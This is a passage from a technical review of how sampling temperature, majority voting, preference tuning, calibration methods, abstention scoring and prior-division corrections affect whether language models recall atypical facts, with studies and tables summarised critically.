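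Xiao and colleagues stress that sharpening whole answers differs from sharpening one token at a time. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Sweden" 45% of the time and "the" 55% of the time, and "the" is followed by "United States" half the time and by "Netherlands" or "Philippines" a quarter of the time each. Sweden is the most probable country, at 45%, but greedy decoding starts with "the" and then produces "United States". Cubing the probabilities of whole answers raises Sweden to 78%, while cubing those of the first token lowers it to 35%. A low temperature can therefore occasionally favour a less typical answer, but only because of how the answers happen to be worded.

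### Why likely answers help on average

The argument for favouring likely answers is that they are right more often. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) had five models, with 126 million to 530 billion parameters, continue 16,000 prompts, and counted the names in each continuation that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. For the largest model, 21% of names were missing from the article with greedy decoding and 33% with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. The error rate was 12 to 15 percentage points lower with greedy decoding at all five model sizes.

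Greedy decoding also made the text much more repetitive, and the model sometimes kept repeating one sentence about cancer statistics. Repetitive text introduces few new names and has fewer chances to drift off its subject, which may explain part of the gap. Lee and colleagues did not record whether the wrong names were typical, so their results support the total column of the table above but not the split between typical cases and exceptions.

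In newer models, temperature seems to matter less. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared temperatures in 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware. A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them, and a model's accuracy at its best and worst temperatures rarely differed by more than three points. However, the study gave the models documents containing the answers, so it tested reading more than recall. A model that has just read the right answer will usually give it a high probability, so lowering the temperature makes little difference.

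Sharpening has improved results in mathematics. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) sampled whole solutions from a base model according to their sharpened probabilities and improved its accuracy without further training. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) got its best results with powers of four or five, and worse results with a power of eight. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that such samplers do not reach the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of computing. Generating several solutions and picking one with a suitable score produced most of the same gains. When they trained a model to match the sharpened distribution directly, the gains were erratic and limited to some models and tasks. They conclude that the benefit comes from extracting solutions to which the model already assigns high probability. That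 would not help when the correct answer is an exception to which the model assigns low probability.

### Voting on facts

Voting among samples, also called self-consistency, suits mathematics because faulty calculations often give many different results, so the right answer can win with well under half of the votes. This advantage disappears when a question has one typical wrong answer.

Voting can still help with factual recall. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, entered a competition in which models had to supply facts from memory, such as the areas of lakes and the cities where people had died. They asked the base version of Gemma 3 27B to complete sentences, drew many samples and kept the answers that recurred. Their score rose from 0.622 with 8 samples to 0.629 with 24 and 0.660 with 64, although they also changed one prompt when they moved from 24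 samples to 64.

The model sometimes named the same city of death repeatedly for a person who was still alive, and voting did not correct these errors. A city is the usual answer to a question about where someone died, but about 40% of the people in this part of the competition were living. Khalil and Mourad fixed some of these errors by first asking the model whether the person was alive, a better-known fact than the place of death.

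Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested voting more widely. They asked five tuned open models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, yes-or-no and true-or-false questions. The questions covered general facts (BoolQ), common sense (Com2Sense), expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE) and events after the models' training. They drew 25 samples for each question at each of two temperatures and compared five ways of combining them:

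- a majority vote
- the response with the highest stated confidence
- a vote weighted by stated confidence
- a vote weighted by how popular the model expected its answer to be
- the "surprisingly popular" rule

Drazen Prelec and colleagues published the "surprisingly popular" rule in 2017 as a way to find the right answer when most people are wrong. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer, and the rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, suppose 80% of people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect 95% of people to agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that Philadelphia is more famous, so they predict that 80% will get it wrong. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 92%, but only 80% of people choose it. "Not Philadelphia" therefore gets more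 votes than predicted, and the rule picks it.

This rule seems well suited to exceptions when some voters know more than others, because anyone who knows that Lindqvist came from Duluth can also guess that most people will say Sweden. But all 25 samples from one model come from the same weights, so a sample that says "United States" is no better informed than one that says "Sweden". Pooling different models could supply an informed minority, but only if some of them know exceptions that the others do not.

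The table gives percentage accuracy at a temperature of 1 for two of the four sets of questions.

| Model | BoolQ, single sample | BoolQ, majority | BoolQ, surprisingly popular | HLE, single sample | HLE, majority | HLE, surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.1 | 61.0 | 60.1 | 27.3 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.1 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 11.7 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
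| Qwen3 32B | 74.8 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 28.2 | 25.1 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.9 | 69.9 | 72.1 | 21.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 |

No decoding method gave a consistent gain across the benchmarks, even with all five models pooled. On BoolQ, majority voting helped two models and made little difference to the other three. With only 100 questions, the uncertainty is eight to ten points either way, so a modest benefit from voting is quite possible. On questions about events after the models' training, every method performed at chance, as expected when no model can know the answer.

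On HLE, the models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. HLE's creators had discarded questions that leading models of the time could answer, which favours questions where a model's first choice is wrong. In the pooled results, taking the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. Almost any method of reversing the models' answers should do well on questions selected this way, which weakens the result as evidence for Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' view that the rule can favour wrong answers. The sample was also only 35 questions. An appendix reports large gains from the rule on HLE, which contradicts both the pooled result and the figures for individual models.

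The Com2Sense results are even harder to interpret. GPT-OSS 120B was right in 65% of single samples but only 41% of majority votes. For voting to lower accuracy that much, the votes on most questions would have to be nearly even. But changing the temperature changed the most popular answer in only 1.5% of cases, so some of the drop probably has another cause.

### Errors that different models share

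Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the failure of voting to correlated errors. On the MATH set of maths problems, when a model's most frequent answer was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of its wrong responses. When several models got the same problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

In another test, models had to choose A, B, C or D in response to each of 10,000 strings of 32 random characters. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a score of up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shared factual knowledge cannot explain this, and neither can a shared preference for "A" alone, because the score adjusts for each model's overall letter preferences. However, two models could agree because both tend to choose a letter that appears in the string, and that tendency would do little to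 explain why models agree that a painter was born in Sweden.

These five models are weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, but tests of newer models have found similar problems. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that participants in a graduate course had drawn from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions. On difficult science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1's samples agreed more often than GPT-4.1 mini's, 89% against 82% on average, but its majority answers were right slightly less often. Ding shuffled the options and found that some of the agreement was on an option's position, not its content. A smaller check on Claude models up to Opus 4.7 found the same overconfidence.

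Reasoning before answering makes errors rarer but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning, so the weights were identical in both conditions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. The effect remained among problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both conditions. But reasoning also cut the share of problems where fewer than half of the samples were right from 37% to 14%.

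Althoubi then tried giving more weight to confident samples, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none clearly beat a plain majority vote. In the smaller model, a high answer probability was a sign of a right answer with reasoning off but of a wrong answer with reasoning on. The benchmarks all used maths or multiple-choice questions, and nobody has shown that reasoning concentrates errors about recalled facts in the same way.

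Voting does the most harm where a model's most likely answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that voting reduced accuracy on 57% of hard science problems for one small model and 66% for another. The formula from Xiao and colleagues predicts that sharpening will also hurt on these problems.

### Rescuing an outvoted answer

Later trials of the surprisingly popular rule have also been disappointing. Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* tested it and several related rules on 871 code-review items judged by four models. Each rule was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. But most of them reduced calibration error, by 21% to 32%, so comparing predictions with votes may be more useful for estimating uncertainty than for choosing an answer.

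*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical reason by proving that the true answer's average lead is at least as large under majority voting as under the surprisingly popular rule. It also proposes an inverse version of that rule, which beat majority voting in the paper's tests. The main proof assumes that models err independently once the true answer is fixed, which excludes the shared error that the original rule was meant to correct, though the paper also extends its results to a more general setting.

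Another approach has a model read all the candidate answers before choosing. In *PoTRE* (2026), such a step recovered 22% to 41% of right answers that had lost the vote. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trained a small model to combine candidate solutions to competition maths problems, and accuracy on one contest rose from 35% for single solutions to 50%. A maths solution contains steps that a reader can check, but a model comparing the bare answers "Sweden" and "Duluth" has no steps to check and must still rely on its prior and its weak memory.

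A method that chooses among samples cannot find the right answer if none of the samples contains it. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) identified this as a limit on such methods in competition maths. If a model gives an exception a probability of 40%, 25 random samples will almost certainly include it, but if the probability is 2%, all 25 will miss it about 60% of the time.

### How preference tuning can sharpen a model

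After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example conversations and then on people's preferences. In preference tuning, raters score or compare responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they like. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters prefer familiar text, and that training on this preference makes the model's most likely responses even more likely.

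They assume that the reward for a response has two parts:

reward = true quality + α × log(base probability).

The base probability is the probability that the base model gave to the response, a measure of how typical the text is. If α is positive, typical text earns a bonus. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, and a number β sets the strength of that penalty. The best solution to this standard problem is

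tuned probability ∝ base probability × e^(reward/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Substituting the reward into the formula produces an extra factor of e^((α/β) × log(base probability)), which equals the base probability raised to the power α/β. Combining the two powers gives

tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β).

Among responses of equal quality, preference tuning therefore has exactly the same effect as sharpening. If α is twice β, tuning cubes the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, so 60% and 40% become 77% and 23%.

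To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but raters found the more typical one more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with base probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

This is good evidence that α is positive, but the size of the effect on a tuned model is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues used the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole response, so dividing 0.57 by a developer's β would not give the actual power. Typical text may also be easier to read. If so, some of the "bias" is a reasonable preference for clear writing, which correctness ratings would not capture.

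### When the bonus affects facts

A preference for familiar text affects factual accuracy most when raters cannot tell the true answer from the typical one. The following table applies the formula to the 60–40 example, showing how the probability of the true exception after tuning depends on how much more reward raters give it for quality. This extra reward is in multiples of β, and the last column assumes that α is twice β.

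| Extra reward for the exception | No typicality bonus | With typicality bonus |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (raters think it is wrong) | 20% | 10% |
| 0 (raters cannot tell) | 40% | 23% |
| 1 | 64% | 45% |
| 2 | 83% | 69% |
| 3 | 93% | 86% |

If raters check the answer and reward the truth, tuning favours the exception despite the bonus. In this example, an extra reward of 1.2β brings the exception level with the typical answer. If raters don't check, the bonus determines which answer tuning favours. The result could be worse than in the middle row, because a rater who reads that a painter named Lindqvist was born in Duluth may think it is a mistake. The rater's own prior would then lower the quality score as well.

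Raters also see only a tiny fraction of the questions that users ask. For the rest, developers rely on the tuned model to generalise, often with the help of a reward model trained to predict ratings. A reward model is usually a language model too, and it may have the same prior about painters with Swedish names. Sharpening does not hurt accuracy when the model already gives the right answer a probability of 99%. The risk is greatest for facts that the model has only partly learned and that raters do not look up.

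This argument rests on the formula, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it. Their pairs had equal correctness ratings, so the data could not show whether raters preferred a typical falsehood to an unusual truth. On factual accuracy, they report that tuned models gave more varied output without becoming less accurate when prompted for several responses with a probability for each. This does not show whether tuning had made the models' factual errors more typical.

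### Lost diversity and calibration

The loss of variety after preference tuning is well documented. When asked many times to name a US state, tuned models kept repeating a few, such as California and Texas. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list states with a probability for each, the average probabilities were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of web text. Tuning had evidently not erased the model's knowledge of the rarer answers.

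They also tracked Tülu 3 70B through its stages of training. On a scale where 100% means maximum variety, the base model's poems scored 45.4%. Fine-tuning on example responses reduced this to 20.8%, and preference tuning then reduced it to 10.8%. More than two-thirds of the loss came before preference tuning, so raters' preference for familiar text cannot be the only cause.

Training on problems with checkable answers can also narrow a model's output. *Scalable Power Sampling* generated eight solutions to each of 100 maths problems and found that 83% of answers were duplicates after such training, compared with 63% for its own sharpening method and 58% for low-temperature sampling. In this kind of training, though, a program rewards right answers whether or not they are typical, so the quality term in the formula is known and no bonus is needed.

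Sharpening should also damage calibration. If tuning cubes the probabilities in the 60–40 example, the model becomes 77% confident in an answer that is still right only 60% of the time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the calibration error of six base models and their tuned versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, given here in percentage points.

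| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 24.5 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that every tuned model was more accurate but less well calibrated than its base version. Most of the loss of calibration came from the tuning itself, and a little came from putting the question in chat format. They compared only the base and final versions, so their results do not separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the fine-tuning before it.

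The rise in accuracy shows that tuning did more than sharpen the models' probabilities. When an answer is a single letter, raising the probabilities to a power doesn't change which option is most probable, so the accuracy of that option stays the same. The most probable option must have changed on some questions, perhaps because tuning taught the models to handle the multiple-choice format better.

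### Do tuned models recall fewer facts?

Tuning sometimes does serious harm when the model has to supply the answer itself instead of picking it from multiple choices. Khalil and Mourad asked four pairs of models for the areas of 100 lakes and other places, and counted an answer as right if it was within 5%. They sampled each model several times per question. The table gives the percentage of places for which the most frequent answer was right, and the percentage for which at least one sample was right.

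| Model | Most frequent answer, base | Most frequent answer, tuned | Any sample, base | Any sample, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72 | 37 | 84 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88 | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 64 | 82 | 77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 71 | 63 | 90 | 87 |

The question format did not cause the drop in Gemma 3, since the tuned 27-billion-parameter model did no better when it had to complete the same sentence as the base model. The size of the drop varied widely by model. In the full competition, with all six kinds of fact, switching to the tuned weights lowered the scores of both Gemma 3 models by 8.5 points and Mistral Nemo's by 1.6 points, but did not lower Gemma 2's.

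Sharpening could explain why right answers disappeared from Gemma 3's samples, since it makes unlikely answers rarer. It is a poor explanation for the drop in the accuracy of the most frequent answer from 88% to 59%, because a sharpened model should mostly keep its first choice. Khalil and Mourad say that the tuned model "forgot facts it learned", but samples alone cannot show whether a fact is gone from the weights or has become harder to recall. They also did not report whether the tuned models' wrong answers were closer to typical values. If they were, the models would tend to underestimate the size of large lakes and overestimate the size of small ones.

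Other comparisons disagree about the effect of tuning. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that tuned models were significantly less accurate than base models on open-ended factual questions and had no systematic advantage on the other factual tests. But *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models know real-world statistical distributions, and the tuned model matched or beat the base model in all six pairs, although every model did poorly. This result is relevant to shrinkage because a good prior should contain such distributions. It suggests that a tuned model can keep or even improve its access to that knowledge while its answers become less varied.

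Results on PopMCQ, the multiple-choice test with famous wrong options, also show no sign that tuning strengthens the pull toward popular answers. The correlation between whether a model answered correctly and how popular its chosen option was came out almost the same for Mistral and for Zephyr, a tuned version of Mistral. However, this correlation largely reflects the test's design and concerns fame rather than typicality, so it could easily stay about the same even if tuning moderately changed the pull toward typical answers.

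## Trials of calibration and prior correction

Suppose a model says with 95% confidence that Lindqvist of Duluth was born in Sweden. A developer could try to lower the model's confidence, make it say "I don't know", or make it give the correct answer, "the United States". Papers often describe all three as reducing hallucination, but only the last tells the user where Lindqvist was born. Lower confidence or a refusal can still be useful, because it warns the user to look elsewhere.

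### Lowering confidence in a wrong answer

Ni and colleagues tried to lower language models' confidence in their wrong answers about films, songs and basketball players. They trained a small neural network to estimate the chance that an answer was right. Its inputs were the language model's own probability for its answer and three popularity signals: how well known the subject was, how well known the answer was, and how many Wikipedia articles mentioned both. They trained the network on half of the answers and tested it on the other half. The table gives averages over six language models and three kinds of question. The last column shows the share of answers that a cutoff on the confidence score correctly classified as right or wrong.

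| Source of the confidence score | Mean confidence in wrong answers | Calibration error | Answers classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.765 | 0.356 | 77.1% |
| Probability, with an adjusted temperature | 0.590 | 0.204 | 77.1% |
| Probability, with a fitted curve | 0.305 | 0.038 | 77.1% |
| Probability and the models' own estimates of popularity | 0.314 | 0.049 | 79.0% |
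| Probability and measured popularity | 0.254 | 0.050 | 83.7% |

With the popularity signals, mean confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050. But most of the improvement in calibration did not depend on popularity. The fitted curve, which only maps each probability to the share of answers at that level that were right, cut calibration error to 0.038. The popularity signals did help separate right answers from wrong ones, which the curve cannot do because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

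Most of this gain came from counting the articles that mentioned both the subject and the answer. For example, a wrong director rarely appears in an article that mentions the film. Counting these articles is close to looking up the answer, so the method does more than correct for a prior.

The signals helped least with birthplaces, where the pull toward typical answers is strongest. They raised the share of answers classified correctly from 68.7% to 71.8% for birthplaces and from 81.9% to 91.4% for films. The most useful single signal for birthplaces was the fame of the city the model named, as one would expect if models fall back on famous cities.

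A developer would also need checked answers for each kind of question. One test kept right and wrong answers in their natural proportions. A network that used the model's probability and the article count had a calibration error of 0.041 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.147 on other kinds. The method also never changes an answer, so a model that called Lindqvist Swedish with 95% confidence would still call him Swedish, perhaps with 25% confidence.

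### Declining to answer

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for hallucination. Under their proposal, each question states a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, then

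expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is above t.

With a confidence target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing raises its expected score from 60 to 70 under ordinary scoring, but lowers it to −20 with the 75% target.

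A confidence target works well for questions such as Adam Kalai's birthday, where a calibrated model has little confidence in any date, but poorly for errors made with high confidence. Suppose a calibrated model is asked where 1,000 novelists who write in Swedish were born. 950 were born in Sweden and 50 in Finland, and the model cannot tell them apart. With a target of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so the model scores best by answering "Sweden" every time, which earns 950 − 450 = 500 points but includes all 50 errors. With a target of 96%, a wrong answer loses 24 points, so the model scores best by always saying "I don't know", which gives up 950 right answers to avoid 50 wrong ones. Because the model cannot tell the novelists apart, no target makes it abstain only on those born in Finland.

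Poor calibration makes the problem worse. Qwen2-7B's average confidence in its answers about players' birthplaces was 75%, far above its accuracy, so it would still give many wrong answers at a confidence target of 50% unless someone recalibrated it first.

Researchers have tried several ways to make models follow such targets. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a new training method to fix a problem with an earlier one, whose developers found that models did not learn to behave differently at different targets. *I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and puts the payoffs in the prompt, along with instructions to be humble and truthful.

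*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to abstain when they are likely to be wrong, and tests them on competition mathematics. One of its measures counts a response as a success if the model either answers correctly or withholds an answer that would have been wrong. By that measure, answering "I don't know" about Lindqvist scores as well as answering "the United States". This is a fair measure of how well a model avoids falsehoods, but it can't show whether a method recovers exceptions.

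### Dividing by the prior

A correction can replace the typical answer with the exception only by changing which answer ranks first. The simplest way to do this is to divide each answer's probability by its prior and rescale the results. Suppose the prior is 90% for the typical answer and 10% for the exception, and the model gives them 60% and 40% after taking the evidence into account. Division gives 0.67 and 4, which rescale to 14% and 86%, so the exception now ranks first.

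Dividing by the prior leaves only the evidence, which here favours the exception by 6 to 1. The model would have given the corrected figures if both answers had been equally common.

Full division picks the exception whenever the evidence favours it, even weakly, and this can make answers less accurate. Suppose the model gives the exception 12% and the other answer 88%. The evidence favours the exception by only about 1.2 to 1, but division still puts it ahead, at 55%. If the model is calibrated, the exception is true in just 12% of such cases, so the corrected answer will be wrong 88% of the time. Even in the 60–40 case, switching to the exception lowers accuracy from 60% to 40%.

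In the opening example, faint evidence moved Sweden from 90% to 73% and the United States from 6% to 24%. Dividing by the prior would make the model answer "the United States", which is right for Lindqvist. But among 100 people with such names and the same kind of evidence, about 73 were born in Sweden. The corrected model would get those 73 wrong and about 24 right.

If the aim is to maximise correct answers, dividing fully by the prior makes sense in only two situations. One is when the model gives the prior too much weight. Suppose the prior favours the typical answer by 9 to 1 and the evidence favours the exception by 40 to 1, so the correct odds are 40 to 9 for the exception. A model that counts the prior twice gets 81 to 40 for the typical answer, and dividing by the prior once restores the correct odds.

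Full division also makes sense if exceptions are more common in the questions than in the training text. If exceptions make up 10% of cases in the training text but half of the questions people ask, the learned prior is wrong for those questions, and division corrects it exactly.

A smaller imbalance needs only a partial correction, such as dividing by the square root of the prior. This gives the exception a probability of 67% in the 60–40 case and 29% in the 88–12 case. The compromise resembles limited translation, Efron and Morris's cap on how far shrinkage can move an estimate.

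The mix of questions in a test strongly affects whether a correction appears to work. If one question in ten concerns an exception, a method has to gain nine percentage points on exceptions for every point it loses on typical cases to keep overall accuracy the same. A test that contained only exceptions would show the gain but not the loss.

### Early corrections for labels and wording

The first corrections for large language models dealt more with labels and wording than with facts. In 2021, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues introduced contextual calibration for tasks such as labelling a review as positive or negative. They replaced the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A", measured the probability the model gave each label, and divided its predictions for real reviews by those probabilities. If the model favours "positive" without a review, the choice or order of the examples in the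 prompt is often the cause. Removing this preference carries little risk when the labels are about equally common.

Holtzman and colleagues used a related method, based on pointwise mutual information, in the same year. It compares an answer's probability after the full question with its probability after only part of the prompt. Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, illustrate the problem it addresses with "computer" and "PC", which mean the same thing but split the probability, so a wrong answer with a single common wording can score higher than either. Holtzman and colleagues' method improved the results of GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on a selection of multiple-choice tests.

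Dividing an answer's probability by its prior is riskier for facts than for word choice, because it can discard real evidence. The share of people named Lindqvist who were born in Sweden is evidence about where a particular Lindqvist was born, whereas the relative frequency of "PC" and "computer" is no evidence about which answer is true.

### Prior-aware decoding

Douglas and colleagues wanted to help models follow instructions that conflict with a familiar pattern. In one of their tasks, the prompt asks for the alphabet without the letter D and already contains A, B and C. Models often continue with D anyway. Prior-aware decoding runs the model once with the full prompt and once with only the letters, which measures the strength of the habit alone. It then scores each possible next token as

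score = L + α × (L − W),

where L is the token's log probability with the full prompt, W is its log probability with the shortened prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction.

With α at 1, this amounts to squaring the first probability and dividing by the second. If the shortened prompt yields the prior, the evidence counts twice and the prior once. The method therefore makes a smaller correction than full division when evidence is weak. It would raise the exception to 80% in the 60–40 example but only to 14% in the 88–12 example.

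Douglas and colleagues tested 11 models on four sets of tasks. With α at 2, the probability of a correct response rose in 41 of the 44 combinations of model and task. For Llama 2 13B, it rose from 4% to 47% when the model had to break an alternating pattern of letters, and from 41% to 59% when it had to alter a familiar sequence. The paper reports an average gain of 30 percentage points, but its individual results average about 15.

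All four sets were designed so that the familiar pattern led to the wrong response, and the researchers did not test ordinary tasks. The formula gives some reason to expect little harm in typical cases. If a user wants the whole alphabet, D has nearly all the probability with or without the instruction, so the correction barely changes its score. But Douglas and colleagues warn that too large an α amplifies noise in the model's probabilities and can severely impair its performance.

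### CoDa

Prior-aware decoding requires someone to decide which part of the prompt to remove. CoDa, which Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their law of overshadowing, searches for it automatically. It hides one token at a time and checks for signs that the model was already overlooking that token. For example, when asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, much as if "African" had been missing from the prompt. CoDa divides each candidate word's probability by its probability with "African" hidden, which favours candidates that depend on "African". It considers only candidates with at least 1% of the leading candidate's probability, so it does not choose a very unlikely word just because its ratio is high.

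Zhang and colleagues report gains for a single model and task of up to 27.9 percentage points on their own overshadowing dataset, 18.3 on NQ-Swap and 13.1 on MemoTrap. The 27.9-point gain came from Mistral 7B, which improved from 21.6% to 49.5% on statements made of random tokens. Llama 2 7B gained only 5.5 points on MemoTrap's science questions.

These benchmarks contain many cases in which the usual answer is scored as wrong. In one part of MemoTrap, the model must end a well-known proverb with an unusual word, such as "thoughts" instead of "words" after "Actions speak louder than". In NQ-Swap, the model receives a document in which another name replaces the right answer, and the real answer is scored as wrong. A gain on NQ-Swap therefore means that the model followed the document more closely, not that it knows more about the world.

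Zhang and colleagues also tested CoDa with Llama 2 7B on five ordinary benchmarks, which are a better check on typical cases. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Greedy decoding | CoDa |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 42.7 | 41.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 22.1 | 24.3 |
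| TriviaQA (facts) | 56.0 | 56.3 |

The gains and losses nearly cancel out. Scores on the two factual benchmarks rose slightly, so CoDa evidently did not introduce errors in many typical cases there. But the totals do not show whether it corrected any errors on exceptions, because a method that rarely changed an answer would produce similar scores.

Hiding a word also helps only if that word is evidence for the exception. In the Lindqvist case, the surname wrongly suggests Sweden. Suppose 2% of all painters were born in Sweden and 20% in the United States. Hiding the surname would lower the probability of Sweden from 73% to about 2%, and of the United States from 24% to about 20%. Dividing the original probabilities by these figures would make "Sweden" even more likely. To remove the right prior, a method would have to keep the surname and hide whatever identifies this particular painter,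 perhaps by asking the same question about an invented Lindqvist.

### PopDebias

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* proposes PopDebias, a correction for multiple-choice questions. The method uses a small set of questions with known answers to learn to predict how much more popular the model's choice is than the right answer. For a new question, it uses this prediction to set a penalty, then reduces each option's probability in proportion to the option's popularity. Finally, it moves all the probabilities closer together to reduce overconfidence.

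In the paper's worked example, a model gives four options probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. The first option is the most popular and the third, which is correct, is the least popular. After the popularity penalty, the probabilities are 22%, 27%, 30% and 21%, so the correct option has the highest probability.

The table shows average accuracy for 22 open models on three versions of PopMCQ, the benchmark that keeps the right answer fixed and varies how famous the wrong ones are.

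| Wrong options | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| All more popular than the right answer ("popular trap") | 43.8% | 75.8% |
| All less popular than the right answer ("reverse control") | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The largest gain, 54.1 points, came from the popular trap, where DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy on multi-step questions rose from 31.1% to 85.2%. The correct answer in the trap is always the least popular option, so a program that ignored the question and picked that option would score 100%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered 29.5% of the same questions correctly when given no options, and its corrected score in the reverse control was 35.9%. Most of the 54-point gain therefore comes from how the test was built, not from facts the model knew but had failed to give.

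The 2.5-point gain on the reverse control is puzzling, though it seems to show that PopDebias did no harm in typical cases. PopDebias penalises the most popular option most, so it cannot move the right answer into first place when that answer is the most popular option and the model has chosen another. If the researchers applied their formula as written, the gain must come from questions that had too few unpopular wrong answers, for which they substituted the random version. Gains on those questions could hide losses on the rest.

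The 7-point gain with random options is more encouraging, because the design does not fix where the right answer ranks in popularity. But many of the right answers were still obscure; in the largest of the four question sets, more than half had a popularity score below 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. GPT-4o had deliberately supplied a mix of famous and obscure wrong answers. A penalty on popular options would help on such questions even if the model did not give popularity too much weight.

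Warning models in the prompt that popular options might be wrong changed accuracy in the trap by between −4 and +3 points in four models.

### Measuring whether the prior counts too heavily

Developers can check whether a correction is likely to help before they apply it. They could collect questions for which the model gives the typical answer a probability of about 60%, sampled in proportion to how often users ask them, and count how often the typical answer is true. If it is true 60% of the time, switching to the exception would lower accuracy. If it is true only 30% of the time and the exception accounts for most of the rest, switching would raise accuracy.

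Overconfidence alone does not justify dividing a model's probabilities by the prior. If tuning has only sharpened those probabilities, the typical answer is still the best guess, and a higher temperature would undo the sharpening.

Tasks where the prompt contains everything needed, such as counting letters, give the clearest sign that a model weights a prior too heavily. Llama 3 8B counted letters much better when told not to rely on prior knowledge. For recalled facts, Ni and colleagues' network could help test for the same problem. They used it only to judge answers a model had already given, but it could also score several candidate birthplaces for the same player. If the highest-scoring candidate were right more often than the model's first choice, the network could replace answers as well as lower confidence in them. A trial would need to report accuracy separately for players from well-known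 cities and from obscure towns.

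## Trials of retrieval

In retrieval, a search system fetches documents about the case and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This provides new evidence, whereas a correction for the prior can only reweigh information already in the model. A page that gives Lindqvist's birthplace as Duluth is evidence about him in particular, so it should outweigh his surname without making the surname irrelevant.

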